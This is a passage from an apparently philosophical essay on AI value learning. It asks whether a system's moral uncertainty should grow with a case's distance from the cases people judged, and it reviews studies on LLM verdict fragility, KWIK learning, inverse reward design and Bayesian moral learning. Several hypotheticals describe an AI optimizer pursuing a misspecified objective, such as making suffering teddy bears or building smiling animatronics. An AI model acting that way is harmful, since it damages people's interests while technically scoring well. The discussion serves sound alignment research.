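Over all 30 scenarios, the average shift was 2.20 points for people and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. Even Centaur, a model trained on millions of human responses from psychology experiments, shifted by only 1.25. On the original wordings, the models' ratings had correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher, so a test on familiar scenarios would not have revealed the problem. Repeating the question would not have revealed it either, since GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings of the campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of only 0.07. All four models are old, and current ones may well interpret such sentences correctly. The results still show that a system can agree with people almost perfectly on familiar cases even though its ratings depend more on the wording than on the moral content.

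### Which edits change a model's verdict

Models can also react to changes that should not matter. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had an AI model edit the posts and asked four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) who was at fault. In a separate test, they left the posts unedited and changed how they asked for the verdict.

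| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (disagreement across three repeats) | 8.3% |
| Alter a trivial detail | 6.9% |
| Remove one sentence | 7.9% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the weather | 8.1% |
| Add a remark meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| Keep the first person but drop the forum's jargon | 21.3% |
| Retell the story in the third person | 27.3% |
| Move the instructions to the system prompt, which precedes the conversation | 22.5% |
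| Ask for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Ask for open-ended advice with no set verdicts | 55.0% |

Small edits changed the models' verdicts no more than asking again did. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) also found that irrelevant text hardly changed GPT-4.1's verdicts on posts of this kind, although it did change those of two much smaller models. Retelling the story in the third person changed more than a quarter of verdicts, yet two reviewers who checked 100 edited posts agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. The models' explanations also sounded more confident after a retelling, even though it added no new facts.

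Some of these changes may be reasonable, because a narrator who admits to having reacted the same way before has supplied evidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a third-person retelling can make someone's intentions more or less prominent. They also adapted their prompts to the form of the story, so the new instructions may account for some of the changed verdicts.

Verdicts changed more often in close calls. Across all the edits to the posts, verdicts that blamed everyone changed 50.6% of the time, and verdicts that blamed only the other party changed 8.9% of the time. The study did not measure distances between embeddings, but if the way a story is told can change a model's verdict, it probably also affects distances computed from the same model. A widening rule built on those distances might then give a wider range to a familiar quarrel because someone else told the story.

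### Is the rule circular?

A usable measure of distance between moral cases has to depend on features such as consent, harm and trust, and depend little on which planet a case is set on, which pronouns it uses or where the instructions appear. The rule that uncertainty should grow with distance therefore looks circular, because the system needs the distance to decide how unsure to be about a moral question, but needs some moral knowledge to choose the features that determine the distance.

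Measuring the distance between moral cases is less circular than it looks, because people can know which features matter without knowing which action is right. Two people can agree that consent bears on the sale of kidneys and still disagree about whether to allow such sales. The students in Verheyen and Peterson's study produced a stable map of moral cases without being asked which actions were right.

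Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether judging similarity as people do helps a machine learn values. They collected human ratings of how moral 50 short actions were and, separately, of how similar the actions were to each other. They then gave simple learning programs the similarities that twenty language models assigned to the same actions. Each program could try 25 actions and learn from their human moral scores, and then had to choose among the other 25. The more closely a language model's similarities matched the human ones, the more moral the program's choices were, both during learning and afterwards. In a simulation with invented scores, programs given badly corrupted similarities did worse than one that ignored similarity.

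Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten ratings of the same actions, including fairness and honesty, and found the same pattern for all except how difficult an action would be. For difficulty, a closer match to human similarity ratings did not clearly help with untried actions. When the programs had to learn the number of characters in each description, human similarity was no longer the best guide. People's sense of similarity thus carries information about values in general, but it does not settle any particular verdict. The 50 actions also all came from one category of an existing ethics dataset, and none resembled the bears.

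A system can also learn what matters from the judged cases themselves. Suppose it describes each case by a list of features and measures the distance between cases x and y as

d(x, y) = Σ w_k |x_k − y_k|

where x_k is 1 if case x has feature k and 0 if it does not, and w_k is the weight of that feature. (Kernels, the similarity functions in Gaussian process models, can contain weights of this kind.) If people approve of the kidney operation when the woman agrees and condemn it when she refuses, consent should get a large weight. If moving a theft from Leeds to Lyon never changes the verdict, location should get a weight near zero. The designers do not have to supply a moral theory.

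This works only for features that vary among the judged cases. The executive decisions that trained Armstrong's AI presumably included no products that could suffer, so they are consistent with any weight on that feature, including zero. With a weight of zero, the capacity to suffer adds nothing to the distance between the bears and ordinary toys. The designers could instead give a large weight to every feature that never varied. The bears would then be far from the judged cases, but so would the theft on Titan if all the judged thefts took place on Earth. To widen its range for the bears but not for the theft on Titan, the system must already have some reason to treat a capacity to suffer as more important than a change of planet.

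The rule is not viciously circular, but it can work no better than the system's grasp of what is morally relevant. If a feature never varied across the judged cases, the verdicts can't show whether it matters. The system has to learn that from another source, such as the books and arguments in a language model's training text, or people who say what they would want to know about a case. People can often say this before they have a verdict. Armstrong, for example, had no settled view of the bears but knew at once that he wanted to find out whether they could suffer. If a feature matters but nobody has thought of it, the system may give it no weight and stay confident.

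## The argument that uncertainty should grow with distance

The case for the widening rule rests on four premises:

1. The judged cases fit many value functions equally well.
2. Those functions diverge more as cases become less like the judged ones.
3. A system should be no more certain than its evidence allows.
4. Far from the judged cases, false confidence costs more than false doubt, because a system that searches for high scores tends to end up where its scores are too high.

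If the first three premises are true, a system should be less certain about distant cases. The fourth explains why this matters. Premise 2 is the weak point because it holds only as a tendency. The argument therefore supports a slightly different rule from the widening rule: a system should be uncertain wherever the value functions that still fit the verdicts disagree, and distance is only a rough guide to where they disagree.

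### Two value functions that fit every verdict

Suppose that every case people judged for Armstrong's chief-executive AI involved living humans and no other creature that could suffer. One value function subtracts all suffering from a plan's benefits, and another subtracts only human suffering. They give the same score to every judged case, so both fit the verdicts perfectly and would fit a million more of the same kind. Under Bayes' rule, evidence shifts belief between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other. A system that starts with a credence of 0.5 in each function therefore still has 0.5 in each after the last verdict.

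The two functions part company over the teddy bears. Suppose the plan brings people benefits worth 3 and the bears' suffering comes to 10 on the same scale. The plan then scores −7 if all suffering counts and 3 if only human suffering counts. When a system has a credence of c in one function and 1 − c in the other, and they give a plan the scores a and b, the variance of the score is

Var(score) = c(1 − c)(a − b)²

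For the bears, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25, so the standard deviation is 5. The variance is zero for every judged case because a equals b.

Soares (2015) gives a similar example in *The Value Learning Problem*, where the training data rates real happy people highly and real suffering poorly. A value function based on people's happiness fits the data, but so does one that gives a high rating to anything human-shaped that proclaims its happiness. A system with the second function might build animatronic figures. Whoever compiled the data could easily have left out a low-rated example of smiling machines, because the point seems too obvious to need one.

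More data of the same kind does not remove the problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches an expert act and infers the rewards the expert was pursuing. According to Villin (2024), one of the method's basic difficulties is that several reward functions can remain plausible even with unlimited demonstrations.

One objection to premise 1 is that functions can fit equally well without being equally plausible. "Suffering counts" is shorter than "human suffering counts", so a learner that favours simple rules might start with a credence of 0.99 in it. The standard deviation for the bears would then drop from 5 to about 1.

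A preference for simplicity can also lead a network to learn the wrong function. In an old parable, retold by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the US army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well. It turned out that the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and the American tanks on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to measure brightness, which is a much simpler concept than "Soviet tank". Soares tells the story with tanks hidden in a wood, so the details may not be historical. In the moral case, it isn't clear which function is simpler. If a network has been trained only on examples of suffering in humans, "human suffering" may be easier for it to represent than suffering in general.

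So the system may reasonably favour one function over another, but its reason for doing so doesn't come from the verdicts. Its confidence about the bears therefore depends on its prior.

### Where the surviving functions disagree

Functions that agree on ordinary cases tend to diverge on strange ones because features that occur together in ordinary life occur separately elsewhere. Armstrong's *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019) gives the example of a willing slave race, bred to enjoy servitude. Real slaves are unwilling, so we cannot tell from people's verdicts on slavery how much they object to the coercion and how much to one being owning another. Armstrong means moral distance, and by that measure ancient China is further from us than *Star Wars* is.

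The surviving functions should be more likely to disagree as cases move further from the judged ones. Suppose a case has m features that never varied among the judged cases, and each has an independent chance, set here at an invented 5%, of being one on which the surviving functions disagree. The chance of at least one disagreement is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 5% with one such feature and 64% with twenty.

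But this is only a tendency, with exceptions in both directions. The scores in the following table are invented, and the system has a credence of 0.5 in each of the two functions.

| Case | Distance from judged cases | Score if all suffering counts | Score if only human suffering counts | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stricter refund policy | Near | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cheaper eggs from caged hens for the staff canteen | Near | −7 | 3 | 5 |
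| Killing settlers on another planet for sport | Far | −999 | −999 | 0 |
| Making the teddy bears | Far | −7 | 3 | 5 |

Buying eggs is an ordinary business decision, and it divides the two functions as sharply as the bears do. The murders on another planet don't divide them at all. A verdict on the hens would also help with the bears. If people condemned the purchase because the hens suffer, the system could drop the function that counts only human suffering, and its standard deviation for the bears would fall to zero although nobody had judged anything like them. (A real system would have more than two candidates. One that counts the suffering of every natural animal, but not of manufactured ones, would survive the verdict on the hens.)

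A learner can be more certain about a case far from its observations than about one nearby. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a learner that has to predict how far any given point on a plane is from a hidden one. Suppose it learns that the hidden point is 5 units from (0, 0) and 5 units from (6, 0). The hidden point must be at (3, 4) or (3, −4). These are mirror images across the line through the two observed points, so the learner can answer exactly for any point on that line. For (1000, 0), hundreds of units from either observed point, the answer is about 997.01 in both cases. For (3, 1), only about 3.2 units from each observed point, the answer could be 3 or 5.

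A defender of premise 2 can reply that human verdicts are not exact measurements. Li and colleagues also consider costs that depend linearly on three features, where an agent that has seen the feature vector [1, 1, 1] cost 3 can infer that [1000, 1000, 1000] costs 3,000. But if the observed cost might have been off by 0.1, the inferred one might be off by 100. When observations are noisy, the linear method that Li and colleagues describe does take into account how many earlier samples lie near the new case. Distance therefore matters because the functions that still fit the data tend to disagree about cases with new features, and because small errors grow when a system extrapolates. Neither reason makes every distant case uncertain, and people who trust a general moral principle will expect little disagreement on the cases it covers, even strange ones.

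### Noticing that the data are ambiguous

To act on this, a system has to detect disagreement before anyone tells it which cases to check. Taylor and colleagues call this problem inductive ambiguity identification. The aim is to train a system to detect cases whose classification is highly underdetermined by its training data, and to report them to people. In the parable, the system should detect that its training data include no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and request a label for one.

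Asking about borderline cases is not enough, because a system can do so and still refine the wrong concept. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in a reference wiki on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical classifier that has learned to identify tanks by brightness and searches for the exact cutoff. It shows its user random patterns of pixels at intermediate light levels. The user, with no idea what is going on, labels them "not tanks", and the system learns that only very bright pictures count. It needed to detect that its user might have meant a different concept. The entry suggests blocking the concept already learned and checking whether the system can learn another from the same data.

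A system can also fail in the opposite way, by asking about everything. Soares describes a system that spends its first week asking whether wind patterns matter and its second asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether happy-looking figures need brains, the programmers have lost interest. To ask useful questions, the system needs some prior view of what might matter morally, just as it needed one to measure distance.

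### Knowing what it knows

Li and colleagues turned the detection of ambiguity into a game, called "knows what it knows" or KWIK learning. Before it starts, the learner receives a set of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The environment presents a case.
2. The learner either predicts the answer or outputs "I don't know".
3. If it predicts and is wrong by more than a tolerance ε, it loses the whole game.
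4. If it outputs "I don't know", it sees the answer, possibly with noise, and play continues.

To succeed, the learner must keep its chance of losing below a limit δ and the number of times it abstains below a fixed bound, even if the cases are chosen to make it fail. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on future cases resembling past ones, which makes KWIK learning attractive for systems that will face distribution shift.

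When there are finitely many hypotheses and the answers are exact, the learner can succeed by keeping every hypothesis that matches all the answers so far. If the remaining hypotheses all give the same answer for a new case, the learner gives that answer. Otherwise, it abstains, sees the correct answer, and drops the hypotheses that got it wrong. Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses abstains at most N − 1 times. With the two functions about suffering, it abstains at most once.

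Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that memorised outcomes might have to abstain on all of them. But there are only 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so a learner that tracks which pairs remain possible abstains at most 89 times. After that it can predict the outcome for groups it has never seen, including ones very unlike those it has seen.

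How well this works depends on the set of hypotheses. For linear functions of d features with exact answers, the learner needs to abstain at most d times. Noisy answers require more abstentions. If the learner has to estimate the share of people who would approve of one action to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the bound is (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) with ε = δ = 0.05, or 738 verdicts on that action alone.

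Rules that combine many conditions can require far more abstentions, and many moral rules have this form. Suppose an action is permissible only if it meets every condition in some unknown subset of 40, such as that everyone affected has consented and that nobody has lied. A verdict of "impermissible" shows that at least one required condition failed, but not which. Li and colleagues note that for rules with n conditions the number of abstentions may grow in proportion to 2^(n/2), which is about a million for n = 40. A learner that instead guesses "impermissible" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, or 41, all of them needless prohibitions. Those mistakes may be acceptable where a wrong permission would be disastrous.

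The most serious limitation is the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses. If every hypothesis ignores the suffering of non-humans, all of them give the bears a score of 3, and the learner answers with full confidence. It may never discover the mistake, because it sees the correct answer only when it abstains, and it abstains only when its hypotheses disagree. The assumption is unrealistic for morality and for most other subjects. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the hypotheses "need to fit in your head" and that the universe doesn't fit.

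Researchers have tried to relax the assumption. Taylor and colleagues mention a version of KWIK learning that tolerates some kinds of missing truth, but even for linear functions the number of questions may grow exponentially with the number of features. The MIRI talk takes a Bayesian approach and requires only a "grain of truth". Let P be an ideal prior over possible ways of labelling cases, and Q the prior the system actually has. The condition is that for every labelling f

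Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k

for some constant k. If k is 100, a labelling that deserves a probability of 0.2 must get at least 0.002. The system can then start out badly wrong, as long as it hasn't ruled out anything important. MIRI reports only early results, which suggest that a system can sometimes perform well and avoid catastrophic behaviour under this condition.

The best reason to make uncertainty grow with distance is that the correct moral view may not be among the system's hypotheses. Measuring how much those hypotheses disagree doesn't capture this possibility. If a case has many features that no judged case had, the system has some reason to suspect that all its hypotheses are inadequate, even when they imply the same judgment.

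### A reward function as evidence

Designers sometimes write a reward function themselves instead of having a system learn one from verdicts, but a written function can also leave unfamiliar cases open. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that takes her reward function literally may drive through it.

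They propose that the robot treat the reward function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. She chose it with certain environments in mind, so it is evidence only of which behaviour she thought good in those environments. A reward function that also penalises lava would have led to the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the robot should consider it just as likely as the one she wrote.

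In their model, the reward for a route is w·φ, where φ lists how much of each feature the route contains and w gives each feature's weight. Alice writes the weights w̃ for a training environment M̃. The robot's belief about her true weights is then

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior, and φ̃ is the average feature list of the routes that w̃ produces in training. β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the reward functions she could have written, so weights under which every possible design would score well get no advantage.

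If the training map has no lava, the lava entry is zero in φ̃ and in every alternative that enters Z(w), so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero and has no effect. If the prior also treats the weights as independent, reading Alice's reward function leaves the robot's belief about lava unchanged, however skilled a designer she is. The robot ends up more uncertain about lava than about dirt and grass because its uncertainty about those two shrinks, while its uncertainty about lava stays the same. The more lava a route crosses, the more uncertain its reward, because the reward contains a larger multiple of the unknown weight. Ellis, Fiondella and colleagues (2021) note a similar problem for navigation robots that learn from demonstrations, which remain uncertain about the reward of features the demonstrations never contained.

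Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, with dirt and grass in the same ratio as before. They compared robots that followed the written reward literally with robots that inferred a range of possible rewards and planned for the worst of them. They measured the share of runs in which each kind of robot touched lava.

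The experiment had four conditions. In the first, the robot had a feature that identified lava, but training had never tested the reward weight on that feature. In the second, two sensors had always agreed during training, but on the test map one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The other two conditions were more realistic, because the robot had no lava feature and received only 50 numbers for each square. In one, Alice fitted a reward directly to those numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. In the other, she trained a classifier to label squares as dirt, grass or target and attached rewards to the labels.

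The robots that inferred a range of rewards touched lava less often in the first two conditions, and did about as well with the raw numbers. Every method did worse with the classifier. A classifier with only three terrain categories has to put lava in one of them, and is likely to label at least one lava square as a target on any map with a fair number of them. Moral systems that first sort a case into a familiar category and then judge the category could have the same problem. If a system classifies the bears as "toys" before it considers their value, it has already lost much of the information that should have made it uncertain.

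Lavaland supports the argument, but its conditions were favourable. A safe route usually existed, and lava was the only unfamiliar thing, so avoiding the unfamiliar was nearly always right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They add that the method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, and that a poor choice of features can make this impossible. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighting of them would match what Alice wants.

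### How much evidence the system has

Premise 3 doesn't specify what counts as evidence. A commenter on the Arbital entry objects that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about two proposed ways of classifying a new picture. If so, the classification is ambiguous only when the system relies on the training pictures alone. The objection has force in the case of the bears. A language model has been trained on many arguments about cruelty to animals, so it should give little credence to the view that only human suffering counts, even if every verdict in its reward data concerned humans.

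The reply on the same page is that a system still learning what its users want cannot assume, at each step, that it has already solved that problem. The objector agrees, and suggests letting easier inferences guide harder ones while monitoring how reliable the lowest level is. Soares makes the related point that a system may already have the information it needs about people, and that the difficulty is designing it to use that information in the right way. The objection is stronger now than when these texts were written, because current language models are trained on so much human moral opinion. But these models may fail to identify which of their opinions are reliable. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best language models misjudged their own competence more than a fifth of the time. Premise 3 still holds if "evidence" covers everything the system has learned,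 but distance from the rated cases then overstates the system's ignorance.

It is also unclear what form the uncertainty should take. A standard Bayesian system always has an exact credence, such as 0.5. *Should you go with your best guess?* asks whether it is sometimes better to suspend judgment, which philosophers often model with a range of probabilities. The choice can change the system's verdict. With a credence of 0.5 that all suffering counts, the bear plan has an average score of −2, and the system rejects it. With a range from 0.1 to 0.9, the average runs from 2 to −6, and the system reaches no verdict. Premise 3 rules out unearned certainty in either form, but gives no reason to prefer an exact credence or a range.

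### Why false confidence might cost more

The danger in premise 4 comes from the AI's search for the option that best meets its objective. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be terrible. For example, an AI that ignores the suffering of bears will accept any amount of it to make a slightly better product.

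A comment on Armstrong's post explains why overrating a plan has a different effect from underrating one. A system that carries out its top-rated plan will probably choose one it badly overrates, but it merely passes over a plan it underrates.

Suppose the best familiar plan is worth 5 and the system scores it correctly. The system also considers ten distant plans, each worth −20, and each score is independently 30 too high or 30 too low with equal probability. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one distant plan scores 10. The system then chooses a plan with that score and ends up 25 worse off than with the familiar one. Now suppose there is only one distant plan, worth 8, and its score is 30 too low. The system chooses the familiar plan and ends up 3 worse off than with the distant one. The tendency to select overrated plans, as in the first example, could also help explain the overoptimization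 that Gao and colleagues found.

One reply is that the missed plan might have been worth 1,000. False doubt does little harm only if good distant plans are rare or not much better than familiar ones. Soares discusses a thesis of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that would suggest they are rare: human value has many dimensions, and failing on a single one could destroy nearly all of it. If so, a plan found by pushing a few dimensions to extremes is probably bad. Someone who rejects the thesis has less reason to accept premise 4, and the thesis has not been tested in experiments like the one with the robot in Lavaland.

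Armstrong proposes an automatic penalty for situations in which the usual associations of a strong preference break down, and accepts that this builds in a bias towards the status quo. A commenter tests the bias by asking whether, if we already lived in a world where everyone was happy and nobody could conceive of liberty, we should change to one like ours. The commenter finds such cases ambiguous and comes to think some bias is justified, but remains unsure why the present should be privileged. Armstrong answers that people's existing values get a special place because the aim is to capture the values they actually have. The penalty is also only a default. For example, older assumptions about sexuality have broken down too, and many people have thought about the result and are content with it.

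A more basic difficulty is that the harm a mistake would do is a reason to act carefully, not evidence about what is true. A system that is 90% sure the bears cannot suffer should still report 90% when an error would be terrible, and take the stakes into account when it decides how to act. The exception is where the evidence runs out and the width of the range depends on a prior that the designers had to choose. If two priors are equally defensible, the designers can reasonably choose the one whose errors would do less harm.

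Even the right range gives no protection if the system ignores it when it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot which maximises its average reward over all the plausible reward functions behaves as if it were certain of the average one. Their robot avoided lava because it planned for the worst case. If the chief-executive AI had a credence of only 0.2 that all suffering counts, the bear plan's average score would be 1. An AI that went by averages would then choose the bear plan over any plan worth less than 1, however wide the range around that score.

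## Whether general moral principles justify confidence about unfamiliar cases

Physicists are confident about how a stone would fall on a planet nobody has visited, because they trust the law of gravity there as much as here. Someone who thinks morality has general principles can likewise be confident about strange moral cases, such as the plan to kill settlers on another planet. On this view, the widening rule would make an AI system more uncertain about a familiar moral question just because the setting is unfamiliar.

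The obvious reply is that many value functions fit the same verdicts, like the two that gave the same answers about human suffering but different ones about the bears. But people seem to cope with this problem using very little data. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, point out that children see only a few noisy examples of adults trading off one person's interests against another's, yet learn to judge situations that neither they nor anyone they know has experienced. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues think children do this by learning how much weight to give abstract principles.

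### Learning the weights on principles

They describe this learning with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which makes inferences at several levels at once. It might infer how one woman treats her brother, how much she cares about family in general, and how much people in her community care about family. Evidence about any of these changes the inferences about the others.

The model has six principles, which cover oneself, kin, one's own group, all people, people with whom one has a reciprocal relationship, and members of a wider cooperative community. Apart from personal attachments, the value that person i places on person j is

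a(i, j) = Σ w_p f_p(i, j)

where f_p(i, j) is 1 if principle p covers the relationship between them and 0 if it does not, and w_p is the weight that i gives the principle. Suppose a woman's weights are 0.3 for kin, 0.2 for her own group and 0.1 for all people, with the rest on herself. She then values a sister in her group at 0.6 and an outsider at 0.1. A learner that knows her weights can predict how she would treat a sister it has never heard of.

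Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. Each decision traded off freshly drawn amounts of welfare, so no two were exactly alike. The learner observed 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, mostly by its own kin and group. It quickly worked out the weights of those agents but stayed quite uncertain about the other group's. Its uncertainty therefore depended on whose decisions it had seen, not on how novel each decision was. (It was unsure what the outsiders valued, which is different from being unsure how to treat them.)

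The simulation was a favourable test, since Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave the learner the same six principles that governed the society and did not fit the model to human data. They acknowledge that designers must choose how much structure to build in. A machine with too little learns slowly and generalizes badly, while one with too much may not be able to represent the morality people have.

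The same kind of model can be applied to settings instead of people. Suppose a system has plenty of verdicts on lies in ten kinds of setting, such as shops, hospitals and courts. On average, lying changes an action's score by −5, and the effect varies between settings with a standard deviation of τ. If the system knows τ but starts with no view of the average, its prediction for a new setting is −5 with a standard deviation of

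τ √(1 + 1/10)

If τ is 0.5, this is about 0.52, and the system can be almost certain that lying will count against an action in the new setting. If τ is 4, it is about 4.2, which leaves a 12% chance that lying will count in the action's favour.

This formula ignores how strange the new setting is, so a spaceship gets the same range as an eleventh kind of office. If the model is right, a system should be somewhat less sure about new settings than about familiar ones, but no less sure about very strange settings than about slightly new ones, which contradicts the widening rule. This result assumes what statisticians call exchangeability, which here means that the system has no reason in advance to expect the new setting to differ from the others. Anyone who suspects that spaceships are morally unlike shops and hospitals will not accept that assumption.

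### Predicting choices about runaway cars

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar model to real judgments from the Moral Machine, a website that asks whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve, which determines who dies. The model describes each outcome by abstract features, such as how many of the people saved are old, female or doctors. It estimates the weight each respondent gives these features and assumes that respondents in the same group have related weights. It can also learn that some weights are correlated, so evidence that a group values infants may suggest that it values pregnant women too.

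Kim and colleagues selected 10,000 people who had each judged 13 dilemmas. They trained the model on the first eight answers from samples of 4 to 128 respondents, and tested it on the other five. Its accuracy improved as the samples grew. A simpler model that treated each respondent separately did not improve, because it could not use one person's answers to predict another's. Comparisons with two further models suggested that using abstract features instead of particular characters, and letting the weights differ between individuals, also helped.

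Kim and colleagues' results are good evidence that weights on principles carry over to new combinations of familiar features. But they provide little evidence about unfamiliar settings, because every test dilemma involved a car with failed brakes and the same set of characters. Kim and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether principles learned from these dilemmas help with other kinds of dilemma.

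The 1,727 American respondents also tended to take longer to answer when the model gave each choice a probability near 50%. All the dilemmas were of the same kind, so the hesitation probably came from closely balanced considerations rather than unfamiliarity. A system with good principles would still be unsure about such cases, however many similar ones people had judged.

### How far a rule reaches

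A learner that thinks in principles still has to decide how general each one is. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that people do this partly by the size principle, which says that a learner should favour the rule that covers the fewest cases while still fitting the examples. Each further example that fits should strengthen the preference. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains the idea with dice. A friend picks a die with between six and ten sides, rolls it 12 times and gets a number below six every time. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided one was about 460 times as likely to as the ten-sided one.

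*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post, describes experiments in which participants saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. When the examples showed people causing an outcome, participants applied the rule to others who caused similar outcomes by different actions. They applied it to people who failed to prevent such an outcome only if the examples had included such failures.

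In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that people needed only a single example to infer that a rule covered only actions. They suggest that people expect a new rule to be about actions because most of the rules they have learned are. One example can justify a good deal of confidence if a learner already knows what rules are usually like.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people use the size principle to decide whom a rule covers. They told 480 adults about an island with its own rules. In most versions, the island had two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and some members of each wore ribbons. A video marked four ribbon wearers from one group as breaking a rule. Participants then judged whether other ribbon wearers were breaking it, including a purple, spiky visitor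 called a Zorg.

| Share of islanders in the group that supplied the examples | Applied the rule to the other group | Applied the rule to the visitor |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 39% | 48% |
| 80% | 48% | 53% |
| 100% | 71% | 72% |

If a rule covered everyone, four randomly chosen offenders would rarely all belong to a small minority. Participants seem to have noticed this, since they extended the rule least often when the examples came from the smallest group. They still extended it more readily than a Bayesian learner with no initial leaning would have.

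When the examples came from a minority, participants applied the rule to the visitor more often than to the other islanders, even though the visitor was the strangest creature in the experiment. A likely reason is that the other islanders had been wearing ribbons all along and the video had marked none of them, whereas the visitor had only just arrived. If a case could not have come up earlier, its absence from the examples is not evidence that the rule doesn't cover it.

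### Five thefts and a stranger on Titan

The same reasoning can be worked through for a moral rule. Suppose people have judged five thefts, all from victims in the thief's own town, and condemned every one. A narrow rule forbids stealing from one's neighbours, and a broad rule forbids stealing from anyone. The system now has to judge a theft from a stranger on Titan, which only the broad rule forbids. (Narrow rules of this kind do exist. Partington and colleagues cite a report that the Mbuti thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from people in villages.)

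If b is the prior probability of the broad rule, its probability after the five verdicts depends on how someone chose the cases. Suppose a researcher picked five local thefts first and only then asked people about them. Both rules predict five condemnations, so the probability stays at b. Now suppose a teacher drew five examples at random from everything the correct rule forbids. Under the narrow rule, all five were bound to be local. Under the broad rule, that had a probability of s⁵, where s is the share of all thefts that are local. The probability of the broad rule is then

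b s⁵ / (b s⁵ + 1 − b)

This is also the system's confidence that the theft on Titan is wrong.

| Prior for the broad rule | Researcher picked cases, then asked | Teacher drew violations, half of thefts local | Teacher drew violations, 90% of thefts local |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

The same five verdicts support anything from 3% to 99% confidence that the rule protects the stranger. Even at 3%, the system is confident, because it is 97% sure that the rule does not protect the stranger. A learner that uses general principles can be confidently wrong about a distant case if it has learned too narrow a principle.

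Developers who collect preferences usually act like the researcher, because they choose the questions and ask people to compare the answers. A list of banned behaviour is closer to the teacher's examples. A system that confused the two could become far too sure that a rule stops where its examples do. *Unspoken Rules* (2018) found that people are sensitive to a related difference. Participants who learned only prohibitions tended to infer that anything unmentioned was allowed, while those who learned only permissions inferred that it was forbidden. Participants were less ready to assume that an unmentioned action was allowed if it might do harm.

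One varied example can be more informative than many similar ones. Suppose the researcher had included a theft from someone in another town, and people had condemned that too. If verdicts are always correct, this rules out the narrow rule. If 5% of verdicts are mistakes, it multiplies the odds of the broad rule by 19, which raises a prior probability of 0.50 to 0.95. Another hundred local thefts, chosen by the researcher's method, would not have changed that probability.

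*Learning social rules* objects that counting examples makes sense for extending arbitrary rules but is a poor way to extend moral ones. A moral rule should have a purpose, so people can ask whether applying it to a new case serves that purpose. Similarly, someone who understands that the formula for a parallelogram's area works by turning the shape into a rectangle can see where else the method applies. *What do moral rules mean?* proposes a similar theory, in which people apply rules flexibly to new situations because they understand the reasons behind them.

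Knowing a rule's purpose justifies more confidence about Titan than five local verdicts do, but the system has to infer the purpose too. A rule against theft protects the stranger if it exists to protect people's control over their belongings, but it might instead exist to keep the peace between neighbours, and then it may not protect the stranger.

### Particularism

Moral particularists doubt that morality consists of principles. Jonathan Dancy, their best-known defender, argues that a feature that counts for an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or count against it. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender. But if the borrower discovers that the lender stole the book from a library, Dancy thinks there is no reason at all to return it to the lender.

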